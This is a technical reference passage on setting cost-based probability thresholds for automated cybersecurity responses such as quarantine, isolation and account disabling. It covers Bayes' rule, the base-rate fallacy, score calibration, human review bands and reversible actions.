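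Trend Micro's advice to exempt critical machines from some responses amounts to a threshold of 100%, which is right only if a mistake costs infinitely more than an attack. With the original costs for the server, a company that exempts it gives up an average of $22,750 each time the probability of an attack is 99%. Accepting that loss may be reasonable for the sake of simplicity if such cases are rare, or if nobody trusts a score of 99%.

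Costs can also differ between cases on the same system. Elkan gives the example of a bank deciding whether to approve card payments. Approving a fraudulent payment costs the bank the full amount, while approving an honest one earns it 2%. Refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20, and refusing an honest one costs $20 in annoyance and lost goodwill. The bank should then refuse a $100 payment when the chance of fraud exceeds about 15%, and a $2,000 payment when it exceeds about 3%, even though nearly all the customers refused at that level are honest. The payroll clerk's laptop could likewise have two thresholds. If a mistaken isolation adds ten times as much cost on payday as on an ordinary day, the threshold rises from 6.7% to 42% on payday.

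### If the prices are wrong

The prices are estimates, and some could easily be wrong by a factor of two:

| Response tier | Original threshold | False-positive costs doubled | False-positive costs halved |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Notify | 0.05% | 0.1% | 0.025% |
| Quarantine | 0.7% | 1.4% | 0.36% |
| Isolate | 6.7% | 12.6% | 3.5% |
| Disable account | 57% | 73% | 40% |

Halving the attack losses has the same effect on the thresholds as doubling the false-positive costs, because only the ratio of the two matters. If false-positive costs are actually twice the company's estimate and attack losses are half its estimate, the correct thresholds are 22% for isolation and 84% for disabling the account.

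An error in a single entry matters less because it changes only the adjacent thresholds. If the loss from an unnoticed attack is $200,000 instead of $100,000, the threshold for notification falls to 0.014% and the others don't change. Adding the $400 for lost trust to the cost of every mistaken isolation raises the threshold for isolation from 6.7% to 8.1%. It doesn't affect the threshold for disabling the account, because that action includes isolation, so both options being compared include the $400.

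If only one compromised laptop in 400 led to a major breach, instead of one in 42, and every tier's remaining loss fell to a tenth, the software should wait for a 42% probability of compromise before isolating the laptop and 93% before disabling the account. At 10%, it should quarantine the file, whereas under the original costs it should isolate the laptop.

A slightly wrong threshold adds little expected cost for cases close to it. The average loss from choosing the wrong one of two neighbouring responses is the distance between p and the correct threshold, multiplied by the sum of the added false-positive cost and the added loss averted. With the original prices, quarantining when the software should have isolated costs an average of $76 when the probability is 7% and $6,240 when it is 30%. Staff therefore don't need to settle whether isolation should start at 6% or 8%, but they should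 worry if the plausible range runs from 3% to 40%.

The same reasoning can be used to test a cut-off that someone chose without considering costs. Canale simulated a language model that isolated machines and accounts automatically once it was at least 80% confident of an attack. It took 16 actions a day, of which 2 were mistaken. Raising the cut-off to 95% left 14 actions a day, of which 1.3 were mistaken. The stricter cut-off therefore avoided 0.7 mistaken actions a day but also dropped 1.3 correct ones. At $1,800 per mistake, it saved $1,260 a day. The dropped cases went to a person, so those attacks continued for longer but may still have been stopped. The stricter cut-off saves money overall only if that delay costs less than about $970 for each real attack. Although the comparison uses the laptop's prices and small simulated counts, it shows why the overall share of correct actions,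 which rose from 87.5% to about 91%, is a poor guide to where the cut-off belongs. The choice depends on the cases between 80% and 95%, nearly two-thirds of which were real attacks.

### Assumptions about costs and risk

The calculation assumes that costs add up from one case to the next, so isolating ten laptops costs ten times as much as isolating one. Nyberg and colleagues make this assumption explicitly in their practice network, where the defender's total cost is a sum over every machine it has shut down or restricted and every successful step by the attacker. In a real company, a second isolation can cost much more than the first if it affects a colleague who was covering for the first laptop's user, or the backup of a server that is already down. It can also cost less if the people it affects are already idle.

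The rule also treats each case as independent, which fails when one bad update makes a thousand harmless laptops look compromised at once.

Finally, the rule is risk-neutral, so it treats a certain loss of $2,000 and a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $2 million as equally bad. That is reasonable for a large company that isolates laptops every day, because the losses average out over a year. It is harder to defend when one loss could close the business.

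Suppose the $200,000 for the critical server is itself an average. In 99 mistaken isolations out of 100, the company loses $100,000. In the other, the server fails to restart and the company loses $10.1 million, which would bankrupt it. If the directors count that larger loss at three times its face value, the average rises to $402,000 and the threshold from 88.9% to 94%. The factor of three is a judgement about how much worse bankruptcy is than an ordinary bill. Because it is explicit, the directors can debate it openly, which they couldn't do with a cautious threshold that someone picked by feel.

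Fear of extreme losses can favour acting more readily, since attacks can cause such losses too. Tripling the laptop's attack losses to account for this risk would lower the isolation threshold from 6.7% to 2.3%.

Hossain and Calboreanu (2026), in *From Reconnaissance to Response*, model the 2023 attack on the casino company MGM Resorts, using a rule that isolates the network when the expected loss exceeds the cost of containment. They put containment at $15 million, the average yearly loss at $92.58 million and the attacker's chance of success at 73.9%, which gives a threshold of about 22%. They count the cost of containment whether or not the attack is real, so the loss averted in the formula is the loss minus that cost. The loss exceeded $122 million in one simulated year in 20, and a company that planned for such a year instead of the average one would isolate at 17%. The example shows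 that larger expected losses lower the threshold, but neither percentage is a usable recommendation. The $15 million matches the ransom that another casino company, Caesars, reportedly paid, and a ransom is a strange estimate of the cost of shutting down a network. MGM's own shutdown contributed to losses of more than $100 million.

A stricter bar may also be right when a mistake hurts people who never accepted the risk. Suppose that $20,000 of the $200,000 falls on the company that runs the server and $180,000 on its customers. If the company counts only its own losses, it will isolate the server at 44%. Applying the ordinary rule to everyone affected counts the customers' losses in full and raises the threshold to 88.9%. Some would go further and count the customers' losses double, which gives 94%. They argue that the company keeps the savings when isolation stops an attack, and that those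 savings don't compensate the customers, who lose money when it isolates the server by mistake and had no say in the matter.

But an attack can hurt the same customers. If isolating the server also spares them $175,000 when the attack is real, the threshold with everyone's losses at face value is 50%. Counting the customers' losses double, in both false alarms and real attacks, leaves it at 50%. To justify a higher threshold, the company would have to give more weight to the harm it does by cutting customers off than to the harm it fails to prevent when an attacker gets in. Many people do think this way about a hospital or bank that switches off a service on suspicion. The case for the extra weight is weaker if customers agreed beforehand to such interruptions and knew what threshold the software used.

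Costs also differ between customers. Taggart and colleagues accept that no single warning rule can be best for everyone when the people who rely on it have different costs. They suggest using research on false alarms and discussions with those affected to choose a common rule for the public. A company that hosts both a clinic's appointment system and an online shop can instead set a different threshold for isolating each server.

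## Estimating the probability that an alarm is real

A threshold is useful only if the company can estimate p, the probability that the laptop is compromised. After an alarm, p depends on both how common compromises are and how much more often the alarm goes off during a compromise than on a harmless day.

### Updating the odds

Bayes' rule combines these two facts. It is easiest to use with odds, the number of real cases for each harmless one:

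odds after the alarm = odds before the alarm × (detection rate / false-positive rate)

The detection rate is the share of real attacks that raise an alarm. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives the probability.

In this reference's first table, the odds before an alarm were 1 to 999, and the 90% detection rate was 100 times the false-positive rate. Multiplying the odds by 100 gives about 1 to 10 after an alarm, a probability of about 1 in 11, which matches the 9% precision in the table.

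The likelihood ratio is the rate at which a detector raises alarms on attacks divided by the rate at which it raises them on harmless activity. A ratio of 100 makes an alarm strong evidence of an attack, but if attacks are rare enough, the alarm is still probably false. Ignoring how rare attacks are is called the base-rate fallacy.

### The base-rate argument

Axelsson (2000) examines how base rates affect security software in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. He starts with a medical test that is correct for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because the healthy people who wrongly test positive far outnumber all the sick people.

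His computer example is a site with a few tens of workstations that writes a million log records a day. He assumes two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records, so one record in 50,000 belongs to an intrusion. With a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, 66% of alarms would be real if the detector caught every intrusion, and 58% if it caught 70% of them. The false-positive rate matters much more than the detection rate. At 1 in 1,000, the site would get 100 false alarms a day, and only about 2% of alarms would be real even with perfect detection.

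Axelsson concluded that a detector's ability to suppress false alarms limits its performance. In the first version of the paper, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999), he doubted that even software that looks for known attack patterns could reach a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 and still catch half the attacks. By 2000 he had compared that target with published tests. Several detectors missed it by a factor of 10 to 1,000, but a few came close.

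Axelsson wanted at least about half of alarms to be real. He based this standard on his own assumption about what a security officer would tolerate, not on costs. Nobody had run experiments on this with security staff, but studies of power station and paper mill operators suggested to him that most would already have lost faith in an alarm that was wrong half the time. At the prices in the worked example, a notification is worth sending if at least one in 2,000 is real. At a precision of about 2%, a hundred false alarms would cost $2,000 in reading time, and two real ones would save $80,000. But the analyst would have to read the hundredth alarm as carefully as the first to get those savings, which Axelsson thought unlikely. Automatic isolation doesn't rely on an analyst's patience, but 2% is still too low for it, since isolation starts to pay at 6.7%.

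### What counts as an event and as an attack

Axelsson also warned that his attack rate was a guess and that the result depends on how much data counts as one event. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) shows how much event size matters. It assumes false alarms on 0.37% of network packets, a good result by the standards of published research. At 2.5 terabytes of incoming traffic a day, a volume from 2011, that rate produces about 442,700 false alarms an hour. If each analyst handled 12 alarms an hour, the organisation would need 36,892 analysts on every shift.

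No organisation works like that. Erbacher cites a survey in which 37% of executives at large companies reported more than 10,000 alerts a month, or about 14 an hour. He accepts that the problem is smaller when software judges whole sessions instead of single packets. His figures are best read as a warning that a false-positive rate means little unless it is clear what it is a share of, such as packets or sessions.

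The term "false alarm rate" can also mislead because its definition varies. Erbacher found papers that use it for the share of harmless cases that raise an alarm, the share of alarms that are false, or the share of attacks missed. Suppose one laptop in 10,000 is compromised and the detector catches 90% of compromised laptops. With a "1% false alarm rate", 99% of alarms are real if the rate is the share of alarms that are false, but only 0.9% are real if it is the share of harmless laptops that raise an alarm.

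Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) replaced the guesses with measurements in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers*. They studied 115.6 million network alerts from four years at an American supercomputing centre and found that 0.01% related to a true attack. That is roughly 11,600 alerts, but the centre had only 11 successful attacks in the period. In one of them, an intruder took over a database server and used it to try 1,069 logins on outside machines, and each attempt set off an alert. Four of the 11 attacks could not be detected from the network alerts.

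At least another 27% of the alerts came from attacks that failed. Precision is 0.01% if only successful attacks count, and at least 27% if failed attempts count too. The company has to use the same definition of an attack when it estimates probabilities as when it estimates costs. In the worked example, the $100,000 loss is for a compromised laptop, so a blocked attempt counts as harmless. The centre's network is unusually open to outside researchers, so a company behind a strict firewall may see a different mix of alerts.

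Of the alerts, 49% were what security staff call benign triggers. The rule correctly matched the activity it was written for, but the activity had a legitimate business reason. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, interviewed 21 practitioners and found that benign triggers account for most of what they regard as false positives. An employee who loses access because of a benign trigger is harmed just as much as if the rule had matched incorrectly, but a list of approved in-house tools can remove many of these alarms.

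In Axelsson's own example, a rule with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 produces mostly real alarms. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026), a paper about how companies narrow their detection rules, therefore goes too far in describing his result as structural rather than a matter of rule quality. How good a rule has to be depends on how rare attacks are, and some rules may be good enough.

### How low the false-positive rate must be

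Suppose one laptop in 10,000 is compromised on any given day and the detector catches 90% of those. Rearranging Bayes' rule gives the highest false-positive rate that still achieves a required precision:

highest false-positive rate = detection rate × odds before the alarm × (1 − precision) / precision

For isolation, this is 0.9 × 1/9,999 × 0.933/0.067, or about 0.125%. The last column below applies each rate to a company with 10,000 laptops.

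| Purpose | Required precision | Highest false-positive rate | False alarms |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Isolate | 6.7% | 0.125% | 12 or 13 a day |
| Disable account | 57% | 0.0068% | 2 every 3 days |
| Meet a 99% target | 99% | 0.00009% | 1 every 110 days |

Even verifying the last rate is hard. To be 95% confident of meeting it, the company would have to monitor its harmless laptops for about 330 days without a false alarm.

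One compromise a day is also a lot for a company of this size. If it has only five a year and each lasts a day, the base rate is one in 730,000, and the highest acceptable rate for isolation drops to 0.0017%. The four attacks at the supercomputing centre that raised no network alerts suggest that counting only the compromises staff discovered would make the base rate too low.

Laboratory test data rarely contains so few attacks. *A Deployment-Oriented and Resource-Efficient Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Explainable DDoS Detection* (2026) tests detectors for floods of traffic that overload industrial networks. On one dataset, where a third of the test cases were attacks, its hybrid detector caught 99.92% of them with a false-positive rate of 0.61%, and almost 99% of its alarms were real. The paper gives the formula for converting such results to a realistic base rate. At one attack in 10,000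 cases, only 1.6% of the alarms would be real. On a second dataset, the hybrid raised five false alarms in 242,315 harmless cases, so 83% of its alarms would be real at the same base rate. A company can't tell from these tests which figure would apply to its own network.

For *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) reviewed 30 prominent security papers and surveyed researchers who had written them. Of the 49 who replied, 77% agreed that the base-rate fallacy is common in the field.

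### Average precision and the weakest case

At the rates in the table, alarms are real often enough on average to meet the thresholds, but the thresholds apply to each case separately. Suppose software disables 100 accounts, 90 with a 99.9% probability that the alarm is real and 10 with a 91% probability. The average is 99%, but the software acts at probabilities as low as 91%. Microsoft's 99% precision figure for containment therefore doesn't show how weak the evidence can be when Defender acts.

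If the average probability of compromise only just reaches the threshold, isolating every laptop saves almost nothing overall. Suppose software isolates 100 laptops, of which 10 have a 50% chance of being compromised and 90 have a 1.9% chance. The average is 6.7%, exactly the threshold for isolation. Compared with quarantining the file, isolation saves about $116,000 on the first 10 laptops and loses about $116,000 on the other 90. The company would save about $116,000 by isolating only the 10 and quarantining the file on the rest.

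Averages can also make the less cautious of two policies look more cautious. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (2016) gives an example from police searches of drivers. Officers search drivers from one group when the chance of finding something is above 25%, and drivers from another when it is above 30%. Searches of the first group still succeed more often, because more of the people searched in that group are far above the cut-off. Likewise, a security product can have high average precision despite a low threshold if many of the attacks are blatant. To find out how cautious the product is, the company should check how many of the cases that only just triggered an action were real.

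### Checking and correcting a score

To test whether the scores are calibrated, the company groups past cases by score and compares the average score in each group with the share that turned out to be attacks. If 1,000 laptops scored about 10% and only 30 were compromised, a score of 10% corresponds to a probability of about 3%. Software that relied on the 10% score would isolate these laptops when it should only quarantine the file, at an average loss of about $1,000 per laptop.

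*Calibration* (2019), a paper on medical predictions, recommends first comparing the average score with the share of cases that are real. If the scores average 2% and only 1% of cases are real, the software overestimates the risk in general. The next check is whether the scores are too spread out, with high ones too high and low ones too low. These errors can cancel out in the average, so software can pass the first check and still be badly wrong at the scores where it isolates machines.

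To correct a score, the company fits a curve that converts it into a probability, using cases that played no part in training the software. scikit-learn's *Probability calibration*, from the documentation of a popular machine-learning library, calls such a curve a calibrator. Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts*, use one with two adjustable numbers. In odds, it is

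corrected odds = δ × (original odds)^γ

δ moves all the odds up or down, and a γ below 1 makes extreme scores more moderate. Franck and colleagues fitted the curve to software that distinguishes vehicles from animals in pictures, using 10,000 test images, and found δ = 0.89 and γ = 0.17. A score of 99% has odds of 99 to 1, which the curve reduces to about 1.9 to 1, or 66%.

If the score is wrong only because attacks were more common in the training data than they are in the company, γ stays at 1 and δ follows from Bayes' rule. For example, if half the training cases were attacks, the odds of an attack were 1 to 1. If the odds on the company's laptops are 1 to 9,999, the correction divides every score's odds by 9,999. A score of 99.9% becomes 9%, which is enough to isolate the laptop but far too little to disable the account.

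A company can also skip the correction and search past cases for the cut-off on the uncorrected score that would have cost least. *Cost-sensitive learning to optimize business metrics*, by the software company Probabl, compares both methods on card payments. A cut-off of 19%, calculated from costs, earned €236,756 on uncorrected scores and €238,328 on corrected ones. The search chose a cut-off of 3% on the uncorrected scores and earned €238,123. The search is simpler, but the company has to repeat it whenever a cost changes, and it doesn't produce a probability that staff could use for another decision.

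Neither method helps much if the software ranks cases badly, because this kind of correction keeps them in the same order. A harmless laptop that scored above a compromised one stays above it. In *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025) tested ten classifiers for malicious Android apps over 30 months. They measured detection by F1 score, which combines precision with the share of malicious apps caught. The classifier with the best F1 never had the most reliable confidence ranking. For most classifiers, F1 fell when the researchers set aside the apps with the least certain verdicts, though it should have risen.

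### Why calibration is hard in security

Checking calibration requires records of many real attacks, and most companies have few. Probabl's data contained 492 frauds among 284,807 payments. The half used for testing contained 246 frauds, enough for only three groups of scores. Probabl warns that the gain from correcting the scores needs confirmation on more data. In medicine, *External validation of clinical prediction models* reports that even 100 events are often too few to measure the average error precisely.

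The company can concentrate on scores near the threshold, where its decision changes. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* treats precise estimates around the decision thresholds as the minimum requirement. If 67 of 1,000 laptops that scored near the isolation threshold were compromised, the true share is probably between 5% and 8%. That range is narrow enough, because small errors near a threshold do little harm. With 100 laptops, the range would be about 2% to 12%. The company would need two and a half months to collect 1,000 laptops if it had 13 alarms a day and all of them scored near the threshold.

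Estimating this probability also requires knowing which alarms were real. Arp and colleagues note that labels often come from services that combine the verdicts of many virus scanners, and that these services are not always consistent. They recommend checking a random sample by hand. This works for alarms, but it rarely finds missed attacks among laptops that raised none. In the worked example, a random sample of 1,000 such laptops has about a 1% chance of including a compromised one. If nobody investigates low scores, they will look safer than they are.

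Finally, a score can lose its calibration because attackers change their methods and harmless software changes with every update. On their main dataset, Herzog and colleagues saw the F1 of every method decline over time, even though they retrained the classifiers each month. They saw no such decline on two of three other datasets, so the speed of change varies.

Franck and colleagues propose a running check for miscalibrated scores. After each outcome, a total goes up if the result fits a particular kind of miscalibration better than it fits the current scores. Otherwise the total goes down, though never below zero. A total above a set limit triggers a warning. The check needs only the scores and the outcomes, so a company could apply it to a product even if the vendor keeps its workings secret.

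The outcomes may arrive late, though. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) points out that the true labels for malware usually come with a significant delay, which limits every check based on errors. At the supercomputing centre, investigations after an attack took 53 days on average. If software lost its calibration in March, it might go on isolating the wrong laptops until May before the running total showed the problem.

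A change in the base rate alone is easier to handle. If a wave of malicious emails makes compromises ten times as common, and the alarm works as before, the odds of compromise after every alarm also rise tenfold. A laptop's probability of compromise would rise from 6.7% to 42%, but the thresholds would stay the same.

### Signals with a common cause

The company can also use Bayes' rule to combine signals, multiplying the odds after the first signal by the likelihood ratio of the second. Together, the signals can justify a drastic action that neither would justify alone. A second signal would have to be about 19 times as common on compromised laptops as on harmless ones to raise the probability from the isolation threshold of 6.7% to the account threshold of 57%.

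Multiplying the likelihood ratios of two signals is correct only if the signals occur independently among compromised laptops and among harmless ones. Suppose the unusual program and the unfamiliar web address each appear on 90% of compromised laptops and 0.9% of harmless ones, so each has a likelihood ratio of 100. If the initial probability of compromise is one in 10,000, the first signal raises it to 1%, and the second, if independent, raises it to 50%.

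But an old in-house tool may cause both signals. Suppose half of the harmless laptops that run the program also contact an unfamiliar address, compared with 90% of the compromised ones. Among laptops running the program, this contact is only 1.8 times as common on compromised ones, so it raises the probability of an attack from 1% to 1.8%. The right response is to quarantine the file, but software that treated the signals as independent would isolate the laptop.

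Software that counts each repeated alert as new evidence can quickly overestimate the odds that an alarm is real. Ten alerts, each with a likelihood ratio of just 2, would multiply the odds by 1,024, even if one misconfigured backup program retrying a failed login had set off all ten. The 1,069 login alerts that Yang and colleagues traced to one hijacked server should count as roughly one signal. In the QNET case, two detection engines raised alarms within the same second. If both reacted to the same file, the second alarm added little evidence.

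Some scoring methods, such as naive Bayes, multiply the evidence from every feature as if the features were independent. When features overlap, these methods count the same evidence more than once and become overconfident. scikit-learn's *Probability Calibration curves* tests naive Bayes on artificial data in which 10 of the 20 features repeat information from two others. A calibrator fitted to the final score can correct some of the overconfidence.

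It is often safer to treat the combination as a single signal and measure how common it is. The company can do this for harmless laptops without labelling any cases, since nearly all its laptops are harmless. If the program and the address were independent, fewer than one harmless laptop in 10,000 would show both on a given day, but in the example with the in-house tool, 45 in 10,000 would.

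## Deciding when to wait, ask a person or act reversibly

So far the software has had to act on the probability calculated from the available signals. It could first get a more accurate estimate by asking an analyst to examine the laptop or by waiting for more signals, but both can give an attacker more time. It could also isolate the laptop immediately and have someone check it soon afterwards.

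### Pricing a review

A company can price a review like any other response. An analyst already takes a quick look at each notification when somebody gets to it. Suppose the company can also order a full review, which takes half an hour, costs $35 of an analyst's time and always gives the right answer. The analyst isolates the laptop if it is compromised and otherwise leaves it alone. If the laptop is compromised, the delay lets the attacker do another $5,000 of damage.

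Once the software has quarantined the suspect file, it has three choices, with these further costs:

| Next step | Cost if harmless | Cost if the attack is real |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nothing more | $0 | $25,000 |
| Review, then decide | $35 | $5,035 |
| Isolate now | $1,800 | $0 |

The formula for neighbouring tiers puts the threshold for a review at 0.18% and the threshold for isolating the laptop without one at 26%. If reviews were unavailable, the software would isolate the laptop from 6.7% upwards. Quarantine without a review is never the best response, because the threshold for a review is lower than the 0.7% at which quarantine alone becomes worthwhile. The software should go straight from notification to quarantine with a review, at about 0.5%.

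A review is worth most when isolating the laptop and doing nothing more have about the same expected cost. At a 6.7% chance of a real attack, each costs $1,679 on average, while a review costs $371. At 20%, a review saves only about $400, because the analyst will prevent fewer unnecessary isolations and the delay will help an attacker more often. Even an instant, faultless review could save at most $1,679 on average, so the company shouldn't pay more than that for one.

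Analysts make mistakes, which narrows the range in which the software should ask them. If they miss a fifth of the attacks and isolate 5% of the harmless laptops they review, the software should ask them only when the probability of an attack is between 0.8% and 16%.

### The reject option

In statistics, the reject option lets a classifier hand over a case instead of deciding it. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) describes the best rule for using it. In the simplest version, either kind of mistake costs 1 unit and handing over a case costs c. If the probability of an attack is p, calling the case harmless has an expected cost of p, and calling it an attack has an expected cost of 1 − p. The system should hand over the case when both exceed c, that is, when p lies between c and 1 − c.

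If c, the cost of asking a person relative to the cost of a wrong decision, is 0.2, a person reviews every case where the estimated probability of a threat is between 20% and 80%. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses this example to point out that the exact probability no longer matters above 80%. A company therefore needs accurate probabilities mainly near 20% and 80%. The range sent to a person narrows as c rises and disappears at 0.5, because a random guess is wrong half the time and so has an average cost of 0.5.

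In the laptop example, the band runs from 0.18% to 26%, in the lower part of the scale, because missing an attack costs much more than isolating a harmless laptop. The cost of a review can also vary. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version of Chow's rule in which c depends on the case. A security team could use it to set c higher for a review at three in the morning than for one at noon.

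Chow also showed how to calculate a system's error rate from the share of cases it rejects at different thresholds. If its software's scores are calibrated, a company could estimate how many mistakes the software makes from the number of cases the software hands over. If the probabilities are wrong, the estimate will be wrong, and the band may be too. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule is not optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. In security, that would mean using past cases to adjust each end of the band separately.

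### When delay closes the band

The $5,000 cost of a half-hour delay is the most uncertain figure in the calculation. If the attacker could do $15,000 of damage in that time, the software should ask for a review only between 0.35% and 10.5%. That range disappears when the delay costs about $24,500, or 98% of what isolation would have saved. The software should then isolate the laptop at 6.7%, the same threshold it would use if there were no analysts.

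A review can come too late to be useful because the attack is fast or because the analyst is slow. If damage builds up at $10,000 an hour, a review that takes two and a half hours is too late. A company with no analysts at night should let its software decide alone until morning, even if the software should ask a person about the same laptop at noon.

### Isolating first and checking afterwards

The company can avoid most of the harm from delay by having the software isolate the laptop immediately. An analyst then checks the laptop within half an hour and releases it if it is harmless. *A Model-Based, Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Automated Cyber Response* (Booker and Musman, 2020) suggests using automation this way, to limit the damage and give analysts time to consider what to do.

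A mistaken isolation now costs $185 instead of $1,800, with $150 for half an hour of work lost by each of three people and $35 for the analyst. Isolation still averts $25,000 if the attack is real, because the analyst doesn't release a compromised laptop. The threshold for moving from quarantine to isolation therefore falls from 6.7% to 0.73%. Quarantine alone is now best only when the probability of an attack is between 0.71% and 0.73%, a range too narrow to matter in practice.

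An action that the company can undo quickly deserves a lower threshold because a fast release reduces the cost of a mistake without reducing the benefit of stopping an attack. But this depends on the company actually releasing harmless laptops quickly. If one harmless laptop in ten still stays isolated for five hours, at a cost of $1,535, the threshold is 1.3%.

When the probability of compromise is exactly 0.73%, the software isolates 135 harmless laptops for each compromised one. Suppose a company with 10,000 laptops and one compromise a day allowed that ratio across all its alarms. With a detector that catches 90% of compromises, it would isolate about 120 harmless laptops a day. Checking them would take 60 hours, enough work for nearly eight analysts. With fewer analysts, a queue would form. If the queue raised the average time to release a laptop to two hours, each mistaken isolation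 would cost $635 and the threshold would rise to 2.5%. The higher threshold would in turn shorten the queue, so the company has to set the threshold and the number of analysts together.

Each mistaken isolation also loses some of the staff's trust, and adding the earlier estimate of $400 for that loss raises the threshold from 0.73% to 2.3%. The estimate may be too high for a half-hour interruption, but 120 interruptions in a day could do more harm than 120 spread over a year.

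The company can spare its staff many of these interruptions by using both kinds of review, though analysts will still have just as many laptops to check. Compared with reviewing first, isolating first costs another $150 if the laptop is harmless and saves $5,000 if it is compromised. Isolating first is therefore better when the probability of compromise is above 2.9%, which is one compromised laptop for every 33 harmless ones. Between about 0.5% and 2.9%, the software should quarantine the file and ask an analyst before isolating the laptop.

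Reversing a mistaken response quickly helps less when much of its cost doesn't depend on time. If an analyst reverses a mistaken account lockout after half an hour, the cost of lost time falls from $7,000 to $500, but restoring access everywhere still takes $1,000 of labour. The threshold for disabling the account falls from 57% to 20%, and even an instant reversal would lower it only to 14%.

A simulation of a chemical plant also suggests that investigating first matters less when the action is reversible. In *Gather or Act*, Ruzbahani (2026) considers an operator who sees that a group of sensor readings has stopped changing. Either a network link has failed or the module that digitises the readings has frozen. Repairing the link takes about 40 minutes and replacing the module takes an hour. After the wrong repair, the plant keeps drifting towards an emergency shutdown, which carries a penalty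 of 100 points. Tracing the link takes two minutes, carries a penalty of 0.2 points and gives the right answer 97% of the time.

Ruzbahani simulated every candidate action from the same starting point under both causes, then weighted the results by the probability of each cause. In deliberately difficult cases, gathering evidence was the best first step in 33.1% of decisions when the plant had no backup channel and 12.5% when it had one. Switching to the backup does little harm, is reversible, and reveals whether the module has frozen. The incidents were equipment faults, nobody was forging evidence, and the costs were illustrative, so the direction of the result is more likely to hold for security than the percentages.

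The study also shows how hindsight can make reviews look useless. When Ruzbahani scored each action with the true cause already known, gathering evidence was the best choice in barely 1% of decisions. A company would make the same mistake if it looked back at an attack and counted the review only as a delay, when nobody knew at the time whether the attack was real.

A time limit on isolation ensures that forgotten laptops are eventually released. In the earlier case where analysts release nine laptops after an hour and forget the tenth for 31 working hours, the average interruption is four hours. If isolation expires after eight hours, the average falls to 1.7 hours and a mistaken isolation costs $690 less on average. But the limit also releases compromised laptops that nobody has checked. If this happens in one attack in ten and removes the whole benefit of isolation, it costs an average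 of $2,500 per attack. The limit is worth having when the chance of compromise is below 22%. Above that, the laptop should stay isolated until somebody has checked it.

### Missed work and hurried reviewers

Releasing a laptop quickly doesn't recover the work missed while it was offline. The $150 for half an hour assumes that this loss grows steadily with time, which is wrong when there is a deadline. If the payroll clerk's laptop is offline for the last half hour before the bank stops accepting payments, the company should use the cost of missing that deadline instead. On payday, that laptop might need a threshold close to the one for an irreversible action.

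The calculations also assume that analysts think about each case. Booker and Musman argue that some of these decisions are probably too subtle for a person in a hurry, although they didn't test this on people. Similarly, Ndichu and colleagues report that analysts skim alerts when most of them are bad. An analyst who has released 100 harmless laptops in a row may well release the next one out of habit. If analysts released half of the compromised laptops this way, isolating first would avert only $12,500 per attack, and its threshold would double to about 1.5%.

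If the software asks before it isolates a machine, an analyst may get into the habit of approving every request, which lets all the software's mistakes through. The company still pays $35 for each review and gives the attacker another half hour, without learning whether the software was right.

### Repeated decisions

Software can also learn more without an analyst by waiting, because an active intruder is likely to set off more signals. Suppose 90% of compromised laptops raise a second signal within ten minutes, compared with 5% of harmless ones, and an attacker does $10,000 of damage an hour. If a laptop has a 6.7% chance of being compromised, waiting ten minutes and isolating it only if a second signal arrives costs about $350 on average. Deciding at once costs $1,679 if nobody is available to release the laptop quickly. Isolating first costs only about $175 if an analyst can check within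 half an hour, so waiting is most useful when analysts are busy or asleep.

Ögüt, Cavusoglu and Raghunathan (2008) study how long to wait before acting on a signal in *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*. They start from the base-rate problem, in which few users are hackers, so acting on every signal is costly but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. They calculated the best waiting time by taking future decisions into account, but found the resulting policy hard to use in many situations, so they also derived a simpler "myopic" policy. *The Configuration and Waiting Time Policies for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2008), which adds the detector's settings to the decision, defines a myopic policy as one that minimises only the current period's expected cost. In simulations, the myopic waiting policy behaved much like the best one and did better than policies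 often used in practice, including "m-strike" policies, which count signals.

Waiting is harder to plan when many alarms need the same analysts. Yue and Çakanyildirim (2007), in *Intrusion Prevention in Information Systems*, model a company that chooses how to configure its detector and whether to investigate alarms or reject the suspicious events outright. Investigation is slower but more accurate. The costs include damage from attacks and the loss from rejecting legitimate events. In this model, the best mixture also depends on how fast alarms accumulate and how fast analysts can clear them, so expensive attacks alone don't justify rejecting events outright.

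A company may also have to decide when to move from one response to the next. *Intrusion Prevention through Optimal Stopping* (Hammar and Stadler, 2021) models a defender who can take three actions in a fixed order, first revoking users' certificates, then blocking internet addresses flagged by the detector, and finally blocking all outside traffic. At every step, the defender either takes the next action or continues to watch. The defender earns 1 point for each step of normal service, loses up to 10 points for each step of an intrusion, and earns a reward for stopping one. If there is no intrusion, each of the first two actions gives up one step's service, and the third gives up all later service too.

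Hammar and Stadler prove that the defender can follow a best policy by using one threshold for each action, and that these thresholds never fall from one action to the next. Blocking all traffic therefore requires at least as high a probability of intrusion as the other two actions. The proof for several actions assumes a condition on the alerts that holds, for example, if an intrusion tends to produce more of them. The result supports the rising thresholds in the laptop example with a different argument, one that accounts for what the defender may learn and do later. To estimate how alerts behave, they ran attacks on a copy of a network with 31 components. The alerts from the two stealthier attackers mostly overlapped with those from normal traffic, so the defender would often have little evidence for crossing a threshold.

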